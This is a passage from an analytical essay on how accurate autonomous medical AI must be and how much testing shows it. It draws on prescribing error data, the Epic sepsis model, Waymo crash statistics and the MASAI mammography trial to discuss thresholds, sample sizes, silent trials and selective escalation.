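The best argument for a relative standard is that delay harms patients when current care is worse than the AI. *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice* cites a study that found a clinically important error in one in 20 prescription items and a serious error in one in 550. If an AI could halve those rates, waiting until it was nearly perfect would expose patients to errors it could have prevented. Wu and colleagues make the same point by asking "compared with what?" In their test, following an AI's advice directly had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing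 nothing.

The right comparison for an AI is whatever would otherwise happen to the patient, since doing nothing is a low bar. An AI that is worse than a specialist may still help someone who has no access to one. The standard also varies among doctors. *The frequency and nature of prescribing problems by GPs-in-training (REVISiT)* cites a hospital study in which consultants made errors in 5.9% of prescriptions and second-year doctors in 10.9%. An AI that had to match the second-year doctors could make nearly twice as many errors as one that had to match the consultants.

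Most people seem to want AI to do better than doctors. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues sent a survey to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. One question described a nurse who refers 84 of every 100 patients whose chest pain is an emergency. Physicians wanted an AI to refer 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need it, and both groups wanted the AI to cut this to 50. Fewer than half of those contacted replied, but the gap between 84 and 100 is large.

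An AI can easily meet a demand for zero missed emergencies by calling every case an emergency, but then it is useless. As Rasmus Arvidsson put it in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, "just make it say that everyone is sick". Also, no finite number of cases can prove that a system will never miss an emergency.

An absolute error limit set without looking at human performance can be one that people don't meet either. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital that introduced an AI for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis, which misclassified the first patient. The team then polled 44 colleagues, who would on average accept errors in 6.8% of cases from an AI and 11.3% from a person. In an earlier test, the AI's error rate was 13% and human readers' was 10% to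 14%, so a 6.8% limit would have ruled out both the AI and the people it was meant to replace.

People are probably stricter with AI partly because they forgive other humans more easily. Women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, another Swedish study, were much more tolerant of a radiologist who missed a cancer, because humans make mistakes. But two of them gave a better reason for being stricter with AI, which was that it could repeat the same error across many patients, while one radiologist having a bad day would miss only a few cancers.

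*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* argues against relying on averages at all, because doctors treat individuals and even an AI with 90% accuracy will harm a considerable number of them. That argument would also rule out human doctors, since a doctor who errs in 5% of prescriptions harms individuals too. A narrower version of the objection is stronger. An AI with the same error rate as doctors may fail different patients, including some whom any doctor would have treated correctly, and those patients have a real complaint even though the average is no worse.

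An absolute standard also prevents bad software from being approved just because current care is worse. But it can do harm when current care already exceeds the limit. Suppose a regulator allows one serious error in 1,000 prescriptions, current care produces one in 550, and an AI working alone would produce one in 800. Rejecting the AI would mean about 570 more serious errors per million prescriptions. I think missing the limit should prompt the hospital to look for a better reviewer or a better AI, but it's a poor reason to send patients back to worse care.

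A relative standard doesn't have to require the AI to make fewer errors, either. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes in its introduction that even a modestly accurate AI could add value by saving staff time and expanding access to care. In the formula, these gains belong in d. An AI that errs slightly more often than its reviewers would is worth using alone, but only if they actually spend the time saved on patients who need it more.

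### One product, many thresholds

A prescribing AI might remind one patient to book a blood test and change another's warfarin dose. These actions should probably have different thresholds, even though the same product performs both. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) classifies autonomy by the combination of task and action for this reason. On its five-level scale, the same system could be autonomous for reminders but only advisory for warfarin.

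The table uses the good reviewer from the first case and invented values for L.

| Action | Harm of an AI error (L) | Threshold for acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding a patient to book a blood test | 0.1 | about 9% |
| Renewing an acne cream | 1 | about 1% |
| Renewing a blood pressure drug | 10 | about 0.1% |
| Raising a warfarin dose | 100 | about 0.01% |

The last row assumes that a reviewer who wrongly blocks a dose increase does only one unit of harm. If too little warfarin were as dangerous as too much, M would also be 100, and the threshold would rise to about 0.8%. The threshold tightens when an AI error does more harm than a reviewer's error. When both can be fatal, the formula allows a surprisingly high rate of fatal errors, which is another reason for a separate ceiling.

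L depends partly on whether the action is reversible. If the AI wrongly refuses a renewal, the patient can phone the clinic the next day, but nobody can undo a bleed. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* includes reversibility in its risk assessment and allows one system to have different levels of autonomy for different functions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes that hospitals divide each workflow into tasks and leave to physicians those that could cause irreversible harm or whose output is hard to verify.

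How accurate a tool must be also depends on who uses it. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated nurses working with AI advice. To keep final errors below 10%, the AI had to be right 89.4% of the time when novices did complex tasks, but only 80.6% when experienced nurses did simple ones. The simulation used data on how people outside nursing rely on AI, so the order of these two thresholds is more believable than the exact percentages.

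Harm also grows with the time it takes to notice a fault. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 requests a day and a fault makes it wrong in 1% of them. If staff find the fault within a week, it affects 70 patients. If they take seven years, it affects more than 25,000. Skin irritation from an acne cream shows up quickly, but a wrong estimate of heart risk may go unnoticed for a decade.

Something similar happened in Britain with QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The version built into SystmOne, TPP's record system, misread some of the codes in patients' records. NHS official David Geddes explained in a letter that TPP had identified the errors in April 2016 and that scores since 2009 might have been inaccurate. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000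 in 2,600 practices. The MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator, considered the overall risk to these patients low, but GPs still had to contact those with incorrect scores.

QRISK2 was an advisory tool, and GPs saw its scores throughout. But each practice had only about 100 affected patients, spread over up to seven years, so any one GP was unlikely to notice a pattern. Case-by-case review is weak protection against a plausible-looking error that becomes obvious only across thousands of cases.

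The formula doesn't distinguish errors that occur independently from errors with a common cause. Suppose one AI has an independent 1% chance of making an error for each of 100,000 patients, and another has a 1% chance of a fault that affects all of them. Both have an expected error rate of 1%. The first will harm close to 1,000 patients, while the second will probably harm nobody but could harm 100,000. A health service can prepare for 1,000 errors spread over a year, but it may be unable to recall and reassess 100,000 people at once, and some would come to further harm while waiting. The second AI therefore needs both a low error rate and a limit on how many patients it can affect before somebody checks its work.

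### What an average error rate hides

Suppose one AI is 98% accurate and makes only minor errors, each doing one unit of harm. Another is 99.5% accurate, but of its five errors per 1,000 cases, four are minor and one is severe, doing 100 units of harm. Per 1,000 cases, the first AI does 20 units of harm and the second does 104, about five times as much despite its higher accuracy.

Prescribing errors probably follow a similar pattern. In the UK study, one in 20 items had an important error. If the serious errors are counted among these, they make up less than 4% of them. But if each serious error does 100 times as much harm as one of the others, the serious errors account for almost 80% of the total harm. An AI could therefore halve the number of prescribing errors and still leave patients worse off if it made the serious ones slightly more common.

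Reviewers may also catch severe errors less often than minor ones. In the test by Wu and colleagues, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a critical test. Omissions, like missing alerts, are hard for a reviewer to spot. The true share may be lower, because the scoring counted some actions as omissions when the AI had implied but not stated them.

To allow for this, a hospital can calculate the reviewer's contribution separately for each type of error, multiplying the error rate by the share caught and the harm per error, then adding the results. The 99.5% accurate AI has an error rate of 0.5%, below the 1% threshold for minor errors, but review would still be worth keeping if the reviewer caught 60% of its minor errors and only 10% of its severe ones. Per 1,000 cases, the reviewer would prevent about 2 units of minor harm and 10 of severe harm, at a cost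 of about 6. Catching more of the severe errors would be worth far more than catching the remaining minor ones.

Judging only the final answer can also hide severe errors. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) found that AI systems sometimes made unsafe decisions on the way to a correct diagnosis. For example, an AI might order a risky scan for no good reason and still name the right disease. If it were acting alone, the patient would already have had the scan.

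The same paper shows that severity is hard to measure. Its clinical annotators agreed least about potential harm. An AI judge rated 50% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians' reference standard, and the clinicians gave a lower rating to 71% of the decisions the AI judge had called severe. When L is large, doubling it roughly halves the threshold, so disagreements of this size matter as much as large differences in the error rate. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if three physicians all rated it so. That makes a severe rating more trustworthy, but it errs in the wrong direction for setting a threshold, because an error that two of the three physicians consider severe would count as milder. A hospital deciding whether to remove review should use the higher estimate of harm and check whether the AI still qualifies.

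## How many cases does it take to show that the error rate is low enough?

A hospital can only estimate an AI's true error rate from the cases that somebody has checked. If those cases contain no errors, the true rate could still be anything from zero up to a limit that depends on the number of cases.

An AI with error rate e gets through n independent cases without a mistake with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which this probability falls to 5%, so an AI any worse than that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, which leaves:

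95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n cases, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate at about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The paper attributes the formula to the statistician Hanley and applies it to series of more than 30 patients. Guidance from the University of York uses a stricter two-sided interval, which raises the 3 to about 3.7.

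One of Utah's prescribing pilots has review stages of 250 and 1,000 patients. If the first 250 cases contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%. If all 1,250 contain none, it is 0.24%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without an error. The Heidelberg drug-switching algorithm made about 185 correct decisions, which is only enough to show that its error rate was probably below 1.6%.

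If an AI makes no errors in 250 cases, that is good evidence that it errs less than once in 50 decisions, but it provides little evidence about rare, serious errors. An AI that only matched the UK general practice rate of one serious error in 550 items would have a 63% chance of making none in 250 cases.

The average can also hide groups with very little evidence. If 30,000 clean cases include only 300 patients with kidney disease, the upper bound on the error rate for those patients is 1%, a hundred times looser than the overall bound. The same applies to a rarely prescribed drug.

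### What one error does to the bound

If the sample contains one error, the upper bound is the error rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing one error or none. The 3 that is divided by the number of cases becomes about 4.7, so a single error in 250 cases raises the bound from 1.2% to 1.9%. With two errors the 3 becomes 6.3, and with three it becomes 7.8.

The table applies this to the thresholds from the previous section, which rest on invented values for harm.

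| Action | Threshold | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding a patient to book a blood test | 9% | 33 | 53 | 86 |
| Renewing an acne cream | 1% | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| Renewing a blood pressure drug | 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| Raising a warfarin dose | 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |

A developer has to fix the stopping rule before the test begins, because extending the test gives the AI another chance to pass. For example, a developer whose AI makes one error in 30,000 cases might continue to 47,000 and then claim a pass. If the AI's true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing at one of those two points is about 7.6% instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise it more.

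A test that allows no errors will also fail most good systems. An AI that errs once in 20,000 decisions has half the error rate that the warfarin threshold allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. To pass such an AI about four times in five, the test would need roughly 194,000 cases and would have to allow up to 12 errors. So 30,000 cases is the minimum, and a developer who plans for exactly that number is relying on the AI being far better than the threshold requires.

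### How to show that an AI is no worse than a doctor

The rule of three suits an absolute limit on the error rate. Under a relative standard, the AI has to do about as well as current care, and a trial that finds "no significant difference" doesn't show that it does. If a doctor and an AI each make 5 errors in 100 cases, the AI's true error rate could still plausibly be five percentage points higher than the doctor's.

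A non-inferiority trial deals with this by fixing a margin in advance, the largest increase in errors that would be acceptable in exchange for benefits such as faster treatment. The AI passes only if the upper confidence limit on the difference is below the margin. When both have the same true error rate p, the number of cases in each group is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

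Suppose doctors err in 5% of prescriptions and the margin, the most by which the AI's error rate may exceed theirs, is one percentage point. The test then needs about 5,900 cases each from the doctors and the AI. That number gives an equally good AI an 80% chance of passing (z = 0.842) and limits the chance to 5% for an AI that is worse by the full margin (z = 1.645). Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 23,500 each.

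Showing that the rate of serious errors is low enough takes far more cases. At a rate of one in 550 and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, each group needs about 90,000 cases, and an AI that made 28% more serious errors than doctors would still fall within that margin.

The test needs fewer cases if the doctor and the AI decide the same cases separately, because only cases where exactly one of them is wrong affect the comparison. If that happens in 6% of cases, testing against the one-point margin takes about 3,700 cases in total instead of 11,800. The choice of margin is a value judgment, and a developer can make almost any AI pass by choosing a wide one.

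### The classic limits on testing

Stricter reliability targets require far more testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, observing one failure would take an expected 1.14 million years of testing on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines. Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the common ones show up first and the remaining ones are rare.

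Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who knows only that software has run without failure for a given time should expect even odds that it will do so for as long again. So 30,000 error-free decisions give even odds of another 30,000, which a service making 1,000 decisions a day would get through in a month.

A developer's good reputation is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If ten earlier products all met their reliability targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own. That is encouraging, but it can't support a claim of one failure in a million.

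Medical decisions are easier to test than aircraft controls in one respect, because they come up slowly in use but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for such systems. In their example, cutting the inputs from ten a second to one a month reduces the expected test time from over a million years to 16 days. A prescribing AI is closer to the slow end. It might decide about each patient a few times a year, but a developer could run it on 30,000 old records overnight.

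An expert who spends five minutes on each of the 30,000 answers would then need 2,500 hours to judge whether they are right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that now that simulation is cheap, the doubt has shifted from whether the test is long enough to whether we can trust whatever decides if an output is correct. For example, an expert who misjudges one case in 100 can't certify an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

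None of this implies a universal limit on what testing can show. The 2011 paper rejects the fixed numbers that others had attributed to the original paper, because the evidence that can feasibly be gathered differs between systems. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that developers can sometimes quantify reliability, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they follow a standard without doing so.

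### How driverless cars accumulated the evidence

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same mathematics to cars in *Driving to safety*. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Showing that they were 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles, and the test would have a 50% chance of succeeding. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles.

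Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving before release. But a few million miles could be enough to assess the injury rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

The record of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, supports both conclusions. Its research papers compared its cars with human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles in 2024 and after 56.7 million in 2025. The analysis Waymo announced in September 2026 covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

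Waymo does not yet report a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumed no deaths and used a national death rate for all kinds of roads.

The comparison has other limits. It covers only surface streets, and the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car is safer than a careful driver. An independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, described in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), found that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's data show fewer injury crashes in Austin too,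 but they cover a later period and a different kind of crash.

A prescribing AI could also build up evidence through limited release, starting with decisions where mistakes do little harm. But Waymo needed other grounds for putting its first cars on the road, and its first passengers took a risk that nobody could yet measure well. Medicine also lacks an equivalent of the crash report. US rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury, but a patient harmed by a wrong prescription may just seem to have got sicker. So a million prescriptions with no reported harm are much weaker evidence than a million miles with no reported crash.

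### Agreement with a doctor is not accuracy

Developers often avoid the cost of expert judgment by counting how often the AI agrees with the treating clinician. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an autonomous primary care system. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where the AI's confidence passed a set threshold, and in 87.0% of the others. The study excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis.

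If clinicians err in 5% of yes-or-no decisions, a perfect AI would have 95% concordance with them, while an AI that copied all their mistakes would have 100%. The AI's error rate on such decisions can be anywhere between the difference and the sum of the clinicians' error rate and the disagreement rate. With 96% concordance and a 5% clinician error rate, the AI could be wrong in 1% to 9% of cases.

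A low rate of agreement with doctors can also mislead. Two doctors who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would agree on only 82% of yes-or-no decisions. An AI that agreed with one of them 82% of the time might therefore be just as accurate as the other doctor.

In practice, errors aren't independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are harder than others. Patients with unusual symptoms are presumably hard for both doctors and AI to diagnose. In the simulated primary care consultations described earlier, physicians often reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing its suggestion, so a concordance study would have counted those cases as successes.

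Automation bias makes a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first even less independent. High approval rates during a supervised pilot may therefore reflect the reviewers' deference as well as the AI's accuracy. Experts who don't know which answer came from the AI should judge every case where the reviewer and the AI disagree, and a random sample of the cases where they agree, since both may be wrong.

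### The cases nobody checks

Many evaluations check only the cases that the tool flagged. Among 1,000 orders, the tool in the first section flagged 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Someone who reviewed only its 108 alerts would find those 9 but not the one it missed. If the tool had flagged 5 and missed 5, the reviewer would find the 5 it flagged and still see no misses. This kind of review can measure positive predictive value but not sensitivity.

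A random sample of unflagged orders would fix this, but it has to be large. If a sample of 300 contains no dangerous orders, up to 1% of unflagged orders could still be dangerous, or about 9 in every 892. The tool might then be missing as many dangerous orders as it catches. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes a sample of 3,000 with no dangerous orders.

A review of only the alerts a system raises can overlook many of its errors. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool built into the software company Epic's record system, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, summarizes a 2021 study of 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. The model raised alerts in 18% of these hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). A review of the alerts alone would have included about 840 sepsis cases but none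 of the 1,709 that the model missed.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

The model had looked better in Epic's own tests, largely because Epic defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

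Doctors' suspicions may also have improved the apparent accuracy. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. An AI that replaced those doctors would lose that clue.

Results varied widely between hospitals. Researchers usually summarize such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, independent tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

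Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It outperformed the first version in all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the cut-off score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so Emory's cut-off would catch fewer than 60% at Michigan. At these cut-offs, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

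The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. They made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to about 42%, although doctors may have recognized many of them without help. Despite the improvement, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

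Large samples didn't prevent these problems. The 3/n bound assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, and testing more cases from the same hospital doesn't make that assumption true. Changing who supplies the information can matter as much as changing hospitals. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomized study of 1,298 members of the public in which older language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers entered the details. When participants described the same scenarios, the models identified it in less than 34.5%. An AI tested on doctors' notes therefore needs a new test before it takes histories from patients.

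### Silent trials and trials with patients

In a silent trial, the AI makes decisions about real patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees its answers. The hospital learns how the AI performs on the hospital's own patients and incomplete records, at almost no risk to those patients. Hiding the answers also keeps the clinicians' decisions independent enough of the AI's for the paired comparison described above.

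Showing clinicians a model's alerts can even change which alerts count as correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert could prompt clinicians to take those steps, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which makes a large effect unlikely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on them. Only the old version ran silently, after the new one had replaced it. Whether or not clinicians saw the alerts, the count would miss patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

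The main weakness of a silent trial is that nobody carries out the AI's decisions. If the AI would have refused a renewal that the doctor approved, the hospital learns how the patient did on the drug but not how they would have done without it. Experts can judge which decision looks better, but confirming their judgment requires a trial that acts on the AI's decisions and compares patients' health.

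Such trials are rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine that found only 19 prospective randomized trials using real-world data. They also have to be large. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. Ruling out an increase of half a percentage point at that rate would take about 9,700 patients per group, roughly twice as many as the trial had. Because the trial randomized clinicians instead of individual patients, it would need even more.

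A hospital can use a silent trial to look for errors that are too rare to detect in a patient trial, and a patient trial to find out whether the AI's apparently correct decisions help anyone. It needs both kinds of evidence if it wants to stop reviewing the AI's decisions, at least for those that could cause serious harm.

### When the model changes

An updated AI is a different system from the one in the trial. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They thought the only way to gain confidence in a fix was to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

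If every update resets the count to zero, frequent updates limit how low an error rate anyone can demonstrate. A service that makes 100 decisions a day and gets a new model every three months will have about 9,000 cases per version. Even with no errors, those cases can only show that the error rate is below about 1 in 3,000, which is still well above the warfarin threshold.

Waymo avoids the reset by pooling miles from different software versions, because splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of its cars, but millions of safe miles driven by older versions could mask a dangerous new one. Waymo uses a separate review to decide whether each new version is ready.

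Hospitals can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on stored cases from the silent trial. Experts have already judged the old answers, so they need to review only the answers that changed. If the update changes 1% of 30,000 decisions, they have 300 cases to review, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. This test catches faults that affect patients like those in the trial, but not faults that appear only with a new drug or a different kind of patient. The test is also unfair if the developer has trained the new version on the same cases.

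Non-inferiority margins can add up over successive updates. If each version can be one percentage point worse than the last and still pass its test, five updates could take the error rate from 5% to 10%. Each new version should therefore be tested against the original standard of care, not just against its predecessor.

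## Can the AI handle some cases alone and pass the rest to a clinician?

Under selective autonomy, a hospital lets an AI decide a case alone only when the AI estimates that its risk of error is low. The AI escalates the rest to a clinician. The share of cases it decides alone is its coverage. Reducing coverage should also reduce the error rate among the cases it still decides, because the AI escalates those with the highest estimated risk first.

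Suppose an AI receives 10,000 requests for repeat prescriptions and would get 200 wrong if it decided them all. In this hypothetical case, it estimates a 0.1% risk of error for 5,000 of the requests, 0.5% for 3,000, 4% for 1,500 and 24% for the last 500. If the estimates are right, the AI would make 5, 15, 60 and 120 errors in the four groups.

| Requests escalated | Coverage | Errors among the requests the AI decides | Error rate |
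|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 of 10,000 | 2% |
| 500 | 95% | 80 of 9,500 | 0.84% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 20 of 8,000 | 0.25% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 5 of 5,000 | 0.1% |

Escalating 5% of the requests prevents the AI from making 60% of its errors. But even when the average error rate is low, the AI can still be deciding cases that a clinician should have seen. In the earlier example, the threshold for renewing an acne cream without review was about 1%. Escalating 500 requests seems to meet it, but the AI would still decide 1,500 requests with a 4% risk of error. Having the good reviewer from that example check them would cut the harm from 60 units to about 31, or about 33 if the burden of the review is included.

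The hospital should therefore compare the threshold with the riskiest requests the AI keeps, which means escalating 2,000 acne requests. For a blood pressure drug, with a threshold of about 0.1%, it would have to escalate half the requests. For warfarin, even the safest group's risk is about ten times the threshold, so the AI shouldn't decide any of these requests.

### Can the AI tell when it is likely to be wrong?

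An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it estimates a 4% risk of error, it should be wrong about 4% of the time. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks are systematically miscalibrated and that large language models are overconfident. If the AI in the example estimates a 0.1% risk of error when the true risk is 1%, it will make about 50 errors instead of 5 in the 5,000 requests it decides at 50% coverage.

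Besides being calibrated, the AI has to rank risky cases above safe ones. An AI that gave every request a 2% risk of error, and did get 2% of them wrong, would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would be useless for choosing which requests to escalate. An AI that ranks cases well but is overconfident is easier to fix, because the hospital can measure the real error rate at each score and move the cut-off.

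A cut-off that works on old data may not work on new patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 scans from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live data differed enough from the old data that the cut-off needed resetting.

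Selective autonomy also makes the tests in the previous section harder. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs 3,000 error-free cases, not counting any that the AI would escalate. The developer also has to set the cut-off for escalation before the test. Otherwise it could choose one that escalates every case the AI got wrong.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on sorting patients by an AI's risk score comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each scan. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether one radiologist is enough when an AI gives the scan a lower risk score. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

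The AI gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

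With the AI, most scans no longer had a second reader, but a radiologist still read every one, so the trial did not test autonomous diagnosis.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
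| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, and the false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups. The best available measure of what the AI-supported readings missed is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the scan failed to reveal them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer of them in the AI group. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI group narrowly met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, because 18% is just under the preset margin of 20%.

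The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. A later screening would probably have caught some of the others, and some might never have caused harm. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers. This suggests that many of the extra cancers were worth finding. But as *Augmentation or erosion* points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

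The trial also removed the second reader from most scans while giving radiologists an AI that scored every scan and marked suspicious areas. The combination did at least as well as double reading, but removing the second reader without adding the AI's help might have done harm.

Most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced, and 11 of them read more than 5,000 scans a year. The trial took place in one country and used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, first author Jessie Gommers said the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan.

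### When the AI is confident and wrong

A software failure stopped the AI from analyzing 342 scans in the trial, and these went to standard reading. Failures like this are easy to escalate because the system produces no score. But when the AI gives a cancer a low score, the result looks normal and nothing prompts anyone to check it. In MASAI, the remaining radiologist could still find such a cancer.

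Researchers have used old scans to estimate what would happen if nobody read the ones an AI rated low-risk. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* found that leaving the 19% of scans with the lowest scores unread would have missed none of the 68 cancers. Leaving the lowest 53% unread would have missed seven, six of which a panel of radiologists judged clearly visible.

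Other studies also found that leaving more scans unread misses more cancers, though the rates differ. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* reports that cutting the number of scans to read by 17% would miss 1% of the cancers, and cutting it by 47% would miss 7%. The AI did much better in a study covered by AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*. Leaving the lowest-scoring 60% of scans unread would have missed none of the cancers that screening had detected, and leaving 80% unread would have missed 2.6%.

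A hospital that tests the AI only against cancers that radiologists detected will think its low scores are safer than they are. According to *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, scans with scores of 1 to 5 accounted for 1.6% of the cancers detected at screening, but 24.3% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists had missed those interval cancers too, so leaving the scans unread wouldn't have made things worse for these women.

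Many interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier scan. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had low AI scores. In 12 of those 19, radiologists who knew about the cancer still found no sign of it on the scan. No AI score cut-off would help with these, because the scan doesn't contain the information.

A better model may not help much either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The update mostly raised the scores of cancers that radiologists were already finding.

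Prescribing has the same weakness. Suppose a patient on warfarin also takes over-the-counter aspirin, which raises the risk of bleeding, and nobody has recorded it. The request looks ordinary, so nothing in it would lower the AI's confidence in its decision. In the example of 10,000 requests, escalating half of them to a perfect reviewer would correct 195 errors, but not the five that the AI was confident about.

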